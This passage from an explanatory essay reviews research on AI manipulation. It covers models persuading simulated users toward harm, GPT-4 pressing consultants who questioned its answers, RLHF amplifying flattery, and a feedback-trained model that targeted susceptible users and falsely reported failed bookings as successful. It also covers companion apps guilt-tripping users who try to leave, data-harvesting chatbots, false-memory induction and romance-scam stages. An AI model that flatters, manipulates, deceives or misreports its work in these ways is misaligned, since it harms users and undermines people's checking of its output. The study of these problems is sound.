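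In a further experiment, when the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.4 and 1.0 points. Telling it to put a particular outcome first raised them by 0.7 and 0.4. Instructions to GPT-5.4 made almost no difference to how well the simulated user resisted. An operator can therefore make some models more or less manipulative just by changing the system prompt.

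### Persuading people to do harm

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests more specifically whether a model will argue for a dangerous belief or act when told to. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) covered 600 topics, from the merits of cake over pie to kidnapping for ransom. They told one model to persuade a simulated user, and another model judged whether its messages contained an attempt. They measured attempts rather than success because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot could turn real people into kidnappers, and because even rare success on such subjects would be serious.

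Many models that would refuse to help someone commit a crime would still try to persuade someone to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion on around 30% of the most harmful topics. The full paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro used empathy and pressure to encourage a simulated user to join ISIS. After FAR.AI told the companies about its results, newer versions of the models made far fewer attempts, according to its later summary, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

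The improvement didn't last at every company. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor. It still complied 75% of the time after the researchers removed a line describing the exercise as research and another urging the model to try its hardest. Setting it to reason for longer before answering reduced its rate from about 90% to about 25%, while the other two models stayed near zero at either setting. These results may not apply to models released since. They do show that a company can train a model to refuse such requests, and that a later release can refuse them less often.

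A model's willingness to persuade also differs from its skill. According to Google's safety report, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than earlier models did, but there was no evidence that it had become more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it probably is more persuasive, because the average odds of people changing sides more than doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that the study was too small to confirm the increase. They are right that a non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, but some of the margins of error were so wide that the data aren't strong evidence of an improvement either.

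### When consultants challenged GPT-4

In one study, staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the 72 who tried to check the model's answers and the researchers' analysis of 4,339 prompts.

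When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 often gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. It told one consultant "You are correct in your assessment", and used "we" as if they were partners. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and conclude that asking a person to check a model's work may not catch its errors, because the model can talk the person out of their doubts.

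A consultant who hears that he is right may feel understood even though the model hasn't changed its recommendation. A detective does something similar when he tells a suspect that he sympathises and then repeats the accusation. But GPT-4 may have had no hidden aim, and may have given arguments because the consultants asked it to justify its answers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask consultants to challenge both correct and incorrect answers. A model that was reasoning well would defend the correct ones and withdraw the others.

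The education writer Stephen Downes criticises the study for using a model from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He says a business student might also defend an analysis against an expert. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4's persistence wasn't necessarily a fault. The study also didn't randomly assign consultants to push harder or more gently, and those who pushed hardest may have received the weakest answers. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, says the entire system of human checking "is compromised". That is too much to conclude from one task and one old model, though the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is still sensible.

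### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found plenty of laboratory evidence that AI can change beliefs, but only limited evidence of how effective it is in real-world settings. In a DeepMind publicity piece, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the company's materials as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but also notes, more accurately, that behaviour in the studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

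Several features of the experiments probably exaggerate a model's influence. Participants were paid and had to keep talking, whereas an ordinary user can stop. They might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In DeepMind's studies, they were judging funds and supplements that didn't exist, so they had no previous experience of them, and they weren't allowed to leave the browser window to look anything up. Someone investing her own savings could search for the fund's name or ask a relative.

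Other features probably make the influence look smaller than it could be. The conversations were short, while the spy recruiters that Burkett describes may spend months becoming someone's confidant. Sabour's team excluded people whose health problems might make them vulnerable to distress, and Shen and colleagues avoided dangerous subjects. These precautions were necessary, but they left out some of the people and situations that cause the most concern.

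Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. People may take more care with $10,000 than with a $1 bonus, but someone desperate about a debt may accept advice that a calm participant would question. The financial and emotional choices in the 2025 trial were hypothetical, so we can't infer from its 61% figure how many people would buy a bad product with their own money.

Using AI judges mainly affects claims about how often models manipulate. People also find manipulation hard to judge. In the study by Shen and colleagues, two trained annotators labelled the tactics in 98 turns of conversation and chose the same label only 55% of the time. An AI judge can apply a definition consistently across thousands of conversations, but if the definition counts ordinary sympathy as manipulation, the judge will repeat that mistake throughout. Changes in people's beliefs and choices are firmer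 evidence because they don't depend on a judge.

The experiments also don't show how many everyday assistants have a hidden aim. A test like FAR.AI's measures what a model does when asked to persuade, but not how often people ask it to. Researchers have run more realistic trials on fraud. For other uses, a company with a shopping assistant could provide some of the missing evidence. It could randomly vary whether the assistant's instructions favour products that earn a higher commission, tell customers afterwards, and compare what they bought, what they returned and whether they felt misled.

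## Flattery and dependence in ordinary chatbots

Training on human ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter people even if nobody gave it a hidden aim. People disagree about whether this flattery counts as manipulation.

### How a taste for praise becomes a habit

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. People can't rate every answer that training requires, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

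P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time if the scores are equal, and will choose A about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher. The developers then tune the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

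Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they open by praising the user's idea, and they choose the praise 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score praise about 0.41 points higher, because the logistic function σ(0.41) is about 0.6. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the tuning. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) In this version, tuning multiplies the odds of a praising answer by e^(0.41β), where β measures how strongly tuning favours high scores. If the chatbot praised the user in 20% of its answers before tuning, the odds would go from 0.25 to 0.25e^(0.41β).

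| Strength of tuning (β) | Answers with praise, if raters choose praise 60% of the time | Answers with praise, if raters choose praise 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 17% |
| 5 | 65% | 8% |
| 10 | 94% | 3% |

These raters slightly preferred answers with praise, and strong tuning on that preference produced a chatbot that praises people 94% of the time, which none of them asked for. The last column shows that the same process nearly eliminates praise if raters slightly prefer answers without it.

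Shapira's team tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several drafts and let a reward model choose among them. As the number of drafts grew, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. Companies' private reward models may score such answers differently.

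Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires identifying false beliefs, which is feasible for questions about capital cities but much harder when someone describes a quarrel with their sister.

The researchers suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem kinder or because a rater may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, it should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The researchers haven't tested this prediction, but it is relevant to any company that trains models on its users' reactions.

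### Training on users' own approval

Paid raters usually judge conversations that other people started, so a model can't adapt to a particular rater's weaknesses. It can learn only what pleases raters on average, much as Forer's sketch suited nearly everyone in his class. When users rate the answers themselves, the conversation may contain clues about the rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might do with those clues. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these habits.

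When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while still advising the other 98% sensibly. Most of these descriptions implied that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. The model showed no difference from the original on common tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

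The safeguards also had mixed results. In one scenario, a booking system failed and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Harmful advice fell only a little when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data.

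Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad advice. Their results show what training can do if some people rate answers this way, but not how many people do. The model was also small and is now old. Still, this is one of the clearest examples of accurate understanding making a chatbot more harmful, because the model had to distinguish susceptible users from everyone else, which it would not need to do to flatter the average rater.

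### The GPT-4o update

About five months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot began praising virtually any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

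OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour, so they changed its system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

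A small group of users tried the new model before its release and liked it, but this trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, since people tend to like a flattering chatbot. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

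OpenAI said that several changes may have contributed to the episode. Its explanation was an early assessment rather than the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI was more cautious than people who sometimes cite the episode as proof that users' ratings made the model flatter them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. It took the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and measured the share that approved.

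On general advice questions, people approved 39% of the time. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of a set of statements describing problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

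The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of differences in percentage points. On the general advice questions, the models approved about 87% of the time, which was an average of 48 points more than people and more than twice as often. These percentages leave out answers that took no explicit side, and a typical model took a side on only 885 of 3,027 questions. The researchers found the same pattern when they classified the remaining answers in other ways.

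They tested these models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The version of GPT-4o they used was older than the withdrawn update, so the update can't have caused its flattery. The CogManip benchmark found frequent flattery in newer models, but it gave them a hidden target, so it doesn't show how often they flatter people in ordinary use.

Cheng's team then studied the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends.

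The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. For their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". So the experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, and some of the difference may have come from the critical one making people feel guilty. A third group with a balanced chatbot would have shown how much.

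Given that choice, people's preference for the flatterer also seems surprisingly weak. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9% higher than the critic's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many people were apparently willing to return to a chatbot that had condemned them. But even a small preference can have a large effect once developers train on it, as the invented example showed.

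Two of the experiments help to explain why the advice worked. In one, the researchers varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, they told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Neither change made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Taking the person's side was effective even without a friendly manner, so the influence didn't depend on the AI seeming to care about them.

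Apparent impartiality may have mattered more. The flattering advice had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective, and participants described the flattering chatbot as "fair" and "objective" about as often as they did the critical one. The flattering chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. If Ruth had asked such a chatbot about her manager, it might have strengthened her grievance while seeming to give her an outside opinion.

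Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". The experiments didn't test this, because they measured intentions immediately after one conversation or reply. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

### Feeling heard by an AI

According to Roos and colleagues, feeling heard depends on attention, empathy, respect and common ground. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

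Flash's *Τα chatbots «δένονται» περισσότερο με τους ανθρώπους*, a Greek news report from February 2026, describes experiments in which young adults exchanged written messages with a stranger, starting with easy questions and moving on to personal ones. They all believed the stranger was human, but half were talking to a character generated by AI. Both groups felt equally close to their partner when the questions were superficial, but those talking to the AI felt closer when the questions were personal.

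The AI used more words about emotions and private thoughts, so it seemed to open up more, and people gave more personal answers in return. Martin's remark to Ruth also encouraged her to disclose something, but here people were responding to the AI's apparent confidences, which were fictional because the character had no past to confide.

In a later stage, researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, whether or not this was true. People who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner than the others did, but still closer than they had at the start. Labelling a chatbot as an AI seems to weaken the connection people feel without removing it. The participants were all students and communicated only in writing.

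In Cheng's experiment, the AI label didn't significantly weaken the effect of flattering advice. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that a label can make people feel less close to a chatbot without making them more resistant to its judgments.

### Users who thought they had made a great discovery

A chatbot's approval has sometimes helped convince people that they were extraordinarily important. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. The conversation began with a question about pi, and Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. Earlier that year, the newspaper had reported on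 a New York accountant who came to believe ChatGPT when it told him that he was living in a false reality and that his purpose was to wake other people from it.

These conversations could escalate because each reply depended on the text before it. If a user suggests that his idea might matter and the model calls it remarkable, the model generates its next reply from a conversation that includes both statements. The user may then make a larger claim, and a model that usually agrees will tend to support that too. Asking the same chatbot for a second opinion is of limited use because its reply still depends on the earlier praise. Brooks began to doubt his discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. As with Ruth, the remedy is to get an opinion from outside the flattering conversation.

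The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard has proposed four ways chatbots could worsen mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. A theory paper, *When the market asks no price*, summarises them: a chatbot might reinforce the person's elation, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage ambitious projects and keep the person awake. Treuer and Incze (2026) write in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that intensive chatbot use may reinforce mistaken beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, contribute to psychotic symptoms.

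They base this on emerging clinical observations, which can't show how often it happens. Someone in the early stages of mania might talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and would perhaps have become just as ill without the chatbot. Transcripts in the best-documented cases do show chatbots endorsing delusions and discouraging doubt. Doing so is a fault whether or not the chatbot caused the illness, as it would be in a friend.

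### Keeping people in the conversation

Flattery mainly appeals to the need for recognition. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, also offer attention at any hour. Their makers usually benefit when people stay longer, so a user's wish to leave can conflict with the company's interests.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied that conflict in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that around four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some tried to make the user feel guilty about leaving, and others hinted at something interesting the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies made people chat up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. Because most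 people stop soon after an ordinary goodbye, a large multiple can still mean only a few extra messages.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. An angry user might write back to insist on the right to leave, which still counts as engagement. The chatbot doesn't need to understand the user to use these tactics, since they work with almost any goodbye. They can also backfire, because participants who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app.

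Other features work over a longer period. A review of relationship research, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describes apps that unlock new abilities for frequent users, and chatbots that appear to need a daily visit. A chatbot that seems to depend on the user also appeals to the need for importance. Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A company normally writes this kind of warning itself, unlike flattery that emerges by accident in training.

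### What people who feel addicted describe

The Character.AI message appears in Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a study presented at the CHI conference. The researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three patterns:

- In escapist roleplay (125 entries), people became absorbed in stories and characters that they created with a chatbot.
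- In pseudosocial companionship (86 entries), they treated a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.
- In epistemic rabbit holes (13 entries), they couldn't stop asking questions.

The remaining entries didn't fit a clear type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work, study or other activities, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person couldn't enjoy old hobbies any more and kept reinstalling the app after deleting it.

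Some of the companionship entries directly describe needs for recognition and attention. One person with low self-esteem got hooked on constant compliments. Another fell in love with a chatbot and felt that somebody was finally focusing on him, unlike a former girlfriend. But the researchers linked agreeableness to only 13 of the 86 companionship entries, and the largest group concerned stories rather than relationships. They think the common attraction is getting exactly what one wants with very little effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. A chatbot can provide this without seeming to understand the user, for example by writing endless adventures to order.

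The people who wrote these posts already thought they had a problem, and the researchers searched for posts about addiction. The study can therefore describe what such a problem is like, but not how common it is or whether chatbots caused it. Cohen notes in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that no clinician assessed the posters. He also reports that those absorbed in roleplay often did better when they took up writing, drawing or games, while those attached to a companion chatbot benefited more from spending time with other people.

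Companion users also depend on a company that can change the companion overnight. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted with grief, anger and distress, which the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports more recent research in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, summarises a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical faults damaged trust and ended some relationships. Grief shows that the companion mattered to these people, but not that they were addicted, since people also grieve for friends and pets.

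### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots heavily are lonelier. In a survey of 404 people described in the same review of relationship research, longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was associated with more loneliness.

Chatbots may make people lonelier by taking time away from other people, or lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Suppose that 40% of lonely people use a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that using one doesn't affect how lonely anyone is. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are lonely, 80 lonely people and 80 others would use one. Half of the users would be lonely, compared with one in seven non-users.

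A longer experiment provides better but still limited evidence. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Some used text and others used voice, and some had to discuss personal topics. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all the groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

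*When the market asks no price* cites another experiment, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which 23.4% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern resembles addiction, in which craving can continue after the pleasure fades. But about 25% would show the same pattern if each person's wanting and liking drifted up or down at random, so the percentage means little on its own. It would be more informative to compare people assigned to a chatbot that sought a relationship with people assigned to one that didn't.

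Some lonely people do seem to benefit from chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used Replika. In it, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These students had chosen to use the app, and those who disliked it had probably stopped, so the survey doesn't show that it would help most lonely people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, covers a 2026 paper in JMIR Mental Health that says chatbots may reduce loneliness in the short term but links extensive use to addiction-like attachment and worsening symptoms.

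Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may feel better that evening but be less inclined to ring a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports a similar combination of effects. To find out which effect matters more over time, researchers could randomly give some lonely people a companion chatbot and others a different pastime, then record for a year how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people.

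### Attachment, addiction or a habit

Many of these studies use words such as "attachment" and "addiction" loosely. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% had light to moderate dependence. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes people whose dependence was light. Self-reports can also understate companionship use, because people may not recognise or admit what they use a chatbot for. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% behaved in their chat logs as if the chatbot were a companion, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of that gap depends on what counted as companionship, since a student who thanks a chatbot and mentions a bad day may only mean to be polite.

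Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied stricter definitions of attachment and addiction in a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots, which Dolan reported in December 2026. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when distressed, using them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feeling distressed when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it displace other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Using a chatbot every day for reassurance needn't involve any of these. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the studies didn't prove true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

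This conclusion is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't show that nobody becomes addicted. The review was small and didn't claim to include every relevant study. The researchers had to recheck their sources because they had lost the detailed records of their original search. The review covered work up to 2025, before the Reddit study appeared. Several people in that study described losing control and neglecting school or work, the kinds of harm the stricter definition requires. Their accounts are a good reason to interview such people clinically and follow them over time, but they aren't enough to establish a new disorder.

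Hours of use alone don't show whether someone depends on a chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and a main way of coping with distress for another. Two widowers might each talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening. If the service went down for a week, one might watch television instead while the other stopped sleeping. A survey that asked only about hours would put them in the same category.

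## AI in social engineering: obtaining secrets, trust and money

A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening will tell it a good deal about his health, his family and perhaps his savings. The chatbot's operator could design it to draw out this information. Fraudsters can also use AI to write to people who think they have made a friend. Researchers have tested how well AI obtains secrets, earns trust and gets people to click on suspicious links, and one team has interviewed people who worked inside scam operations.

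### A sympathetic chatbot that collects personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. They randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one about any subject they liked. The participants thought the study was about their experience of using the chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards.

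- The benign chatbot had no instructions about personal information.
- The direct chatbot asked for it openly.
- The user-benefits chatbot dealt with the person's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also expressed sympathy, validated the person's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The researchers used another model to count the personal details in each conversation. They also checked some participants' answers against recruitment records and found 40 people who had given false details.

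| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Lower | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | Lower | 4 |
| User-benefits | Most | Higher | 17 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |

The reciprocal chatbot collected less information than the two blunter ones, but people trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and thought its questions just as relevant and justified. Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with it, whereas people expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot. Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal strategy the most effective, which is true if the attacker wants honest answers from an unsuspecting person rather than as many answers as possible.

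The sympathetic chatbot may have collected more personal information than the benign one because it asked for it, which the benign one rarely did. The user-benefits chatbot is a closer comparison, since it asked about as often and also dealt with users' requests first. Compared with that chatbot, adding sympathy, stories and promises reduced the number of details people gave. The count appears to include made-up details, so the blunter chatbots' lead in true information is probably smaller than it looks. The additions therefore seem to have made people less wary and more honest, rather than more talkative.

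The timing of the questions may have mattered too. When one person asked for help changing jobs, the user-benefits chatbot asked for their name and age, and they had to repeat their question. The reciprocal chatbot's questions usually followed from what the person had just said. A few people disliked its stories, which they found inauthentic coming from a machine.

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health. In a separate comparison, the researchers used a form to ask people for personal information in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the data-collecting chatbots. A question asked in conversation can look like interest, whereas the same question on a form is obviously there to collect information and is easy to leave blank.

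The largest of the three models collected the most. People noticed that it asked for a lot, but they didn't consider it riskier than the smaller ones.

### Do people tell machines more?

People might tell a machine things they would hide from a person, because it can't be shocked or gossip about them. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which people who thought they were dealing with a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and worried less about the impression they made.

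Their own experiment found the opposite. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone read the same conversation, but the other party was either a doctor in person, a doctor on a chat app or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor on the app and 3.85 with the chatbot.

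The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the app was not statistically significant. Many people in the app doctor's group may not have believed they were chatting with a doctor. Their average answer to whether they had been chatting with a machine was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prefer to talk face to face than that they distrust machines in particular. It also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary consultation.

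Studies of robots also have mixed results. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more and more to a social robot over ten conversations, and an earlier one in which people shared more with a human than with a robot. The two results are compatible, since people might also have opened up to a human over ten conversations. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* reports similar disagreement about chatbots that seem to confide in the user. One encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, while another created no intimacy.

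Whether people prefer to confide in a machine may depend on what they fear. They may prefer one if they dread a doctor's disapproval, or avoid one if they worry about a company storing the conversation. Alsaad and colleagues asked about a heavily stigmatized symptom that could affect a person's treatment, whereas the people in Zhan's experiment mostly gave away everyday facts.

### Chatbots that question witnesses

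An interviewer can also change what a person remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

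One group answered in a written survey, and another answered a chatbot that asked a fixed list of questions. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If a witness accepted that there had been a car, this chatbot confirmed it, explained why the camera mattered and praised the witness's attention to detail. A control group answered none of these questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

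| Questioning | False details accepted at once | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, so people who talked to the confirming chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of them. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as the share of people misled, but someone could accept one false detail and reject the other four. The confirming chatbot's group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group at first, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's memories had become worse.

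Asking the questions through a scripted chatbot rather than a survey made no significant difference. The harm came mainly from the confirmation. A witness who is unsure about a car has good reason to defer to a police system that seems to know there was one, much as a suspect may defer to a detective who claims to have proof. The chatbot didn't need to understand the witness, since it agreed with everybody. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a police officer who confirms wrong answers.

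*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 180 people, in which discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary of it. A conversation may offer more chances to repeat a false detail.

Chatbots that ask neutral questions can also help witnesses remember. In Dando and Adam's *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), 60 people gave a short account of an event ten minutes after it happened, half to a person and half to the chatbot ChatCharlie. Another 30 gave no early account. In a full interview a week later, people who had used the chatbot remembered 57 correct details on average, compared with 52 for those who had spoken to a person and 38 for those who had given no early account. The chatbot users' accounts were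 also more accurate than those of the last group. Recalling an event soon afterwards helps to fix it in memory, and ChatCharlie added no false information.

### Romance-baiting, stage by stage

In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance online over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived human trafficking. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia hold such workers in guarded compounds and threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas.

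The researchers call the first stage the hook. Workers write to large numbers of people, often through dating profiles or by pretending to have reached a wrong number. In the first few conversations they ask about each person's age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts, and encourage the rest to move to an encrypted app.

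The second stage, the line, takes the most time. The worker writes every day, mirrors the victim's interests and values, and gradually reveals an invented past. The character is usually attractive, rich and self-made, so they seem unlikely to want the victim's money. One Malaysian survivor said the training covered how to give targets "emotional value" and how to use the Enneagram, which sorts people into nine personality types. This account doesn't show that the typology helped. Because of the Barnum effect, a victim might have agreed with a description of any of the nine types.

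In the last stage, called the "sinker", senior staff take over. They introduce the victim to an investment website that shows false profits, and often allow a few small withdrawals. They then press for larger, urgent investments. When the victim tries to take the money out, they invent fees or technical faults and demand more money.

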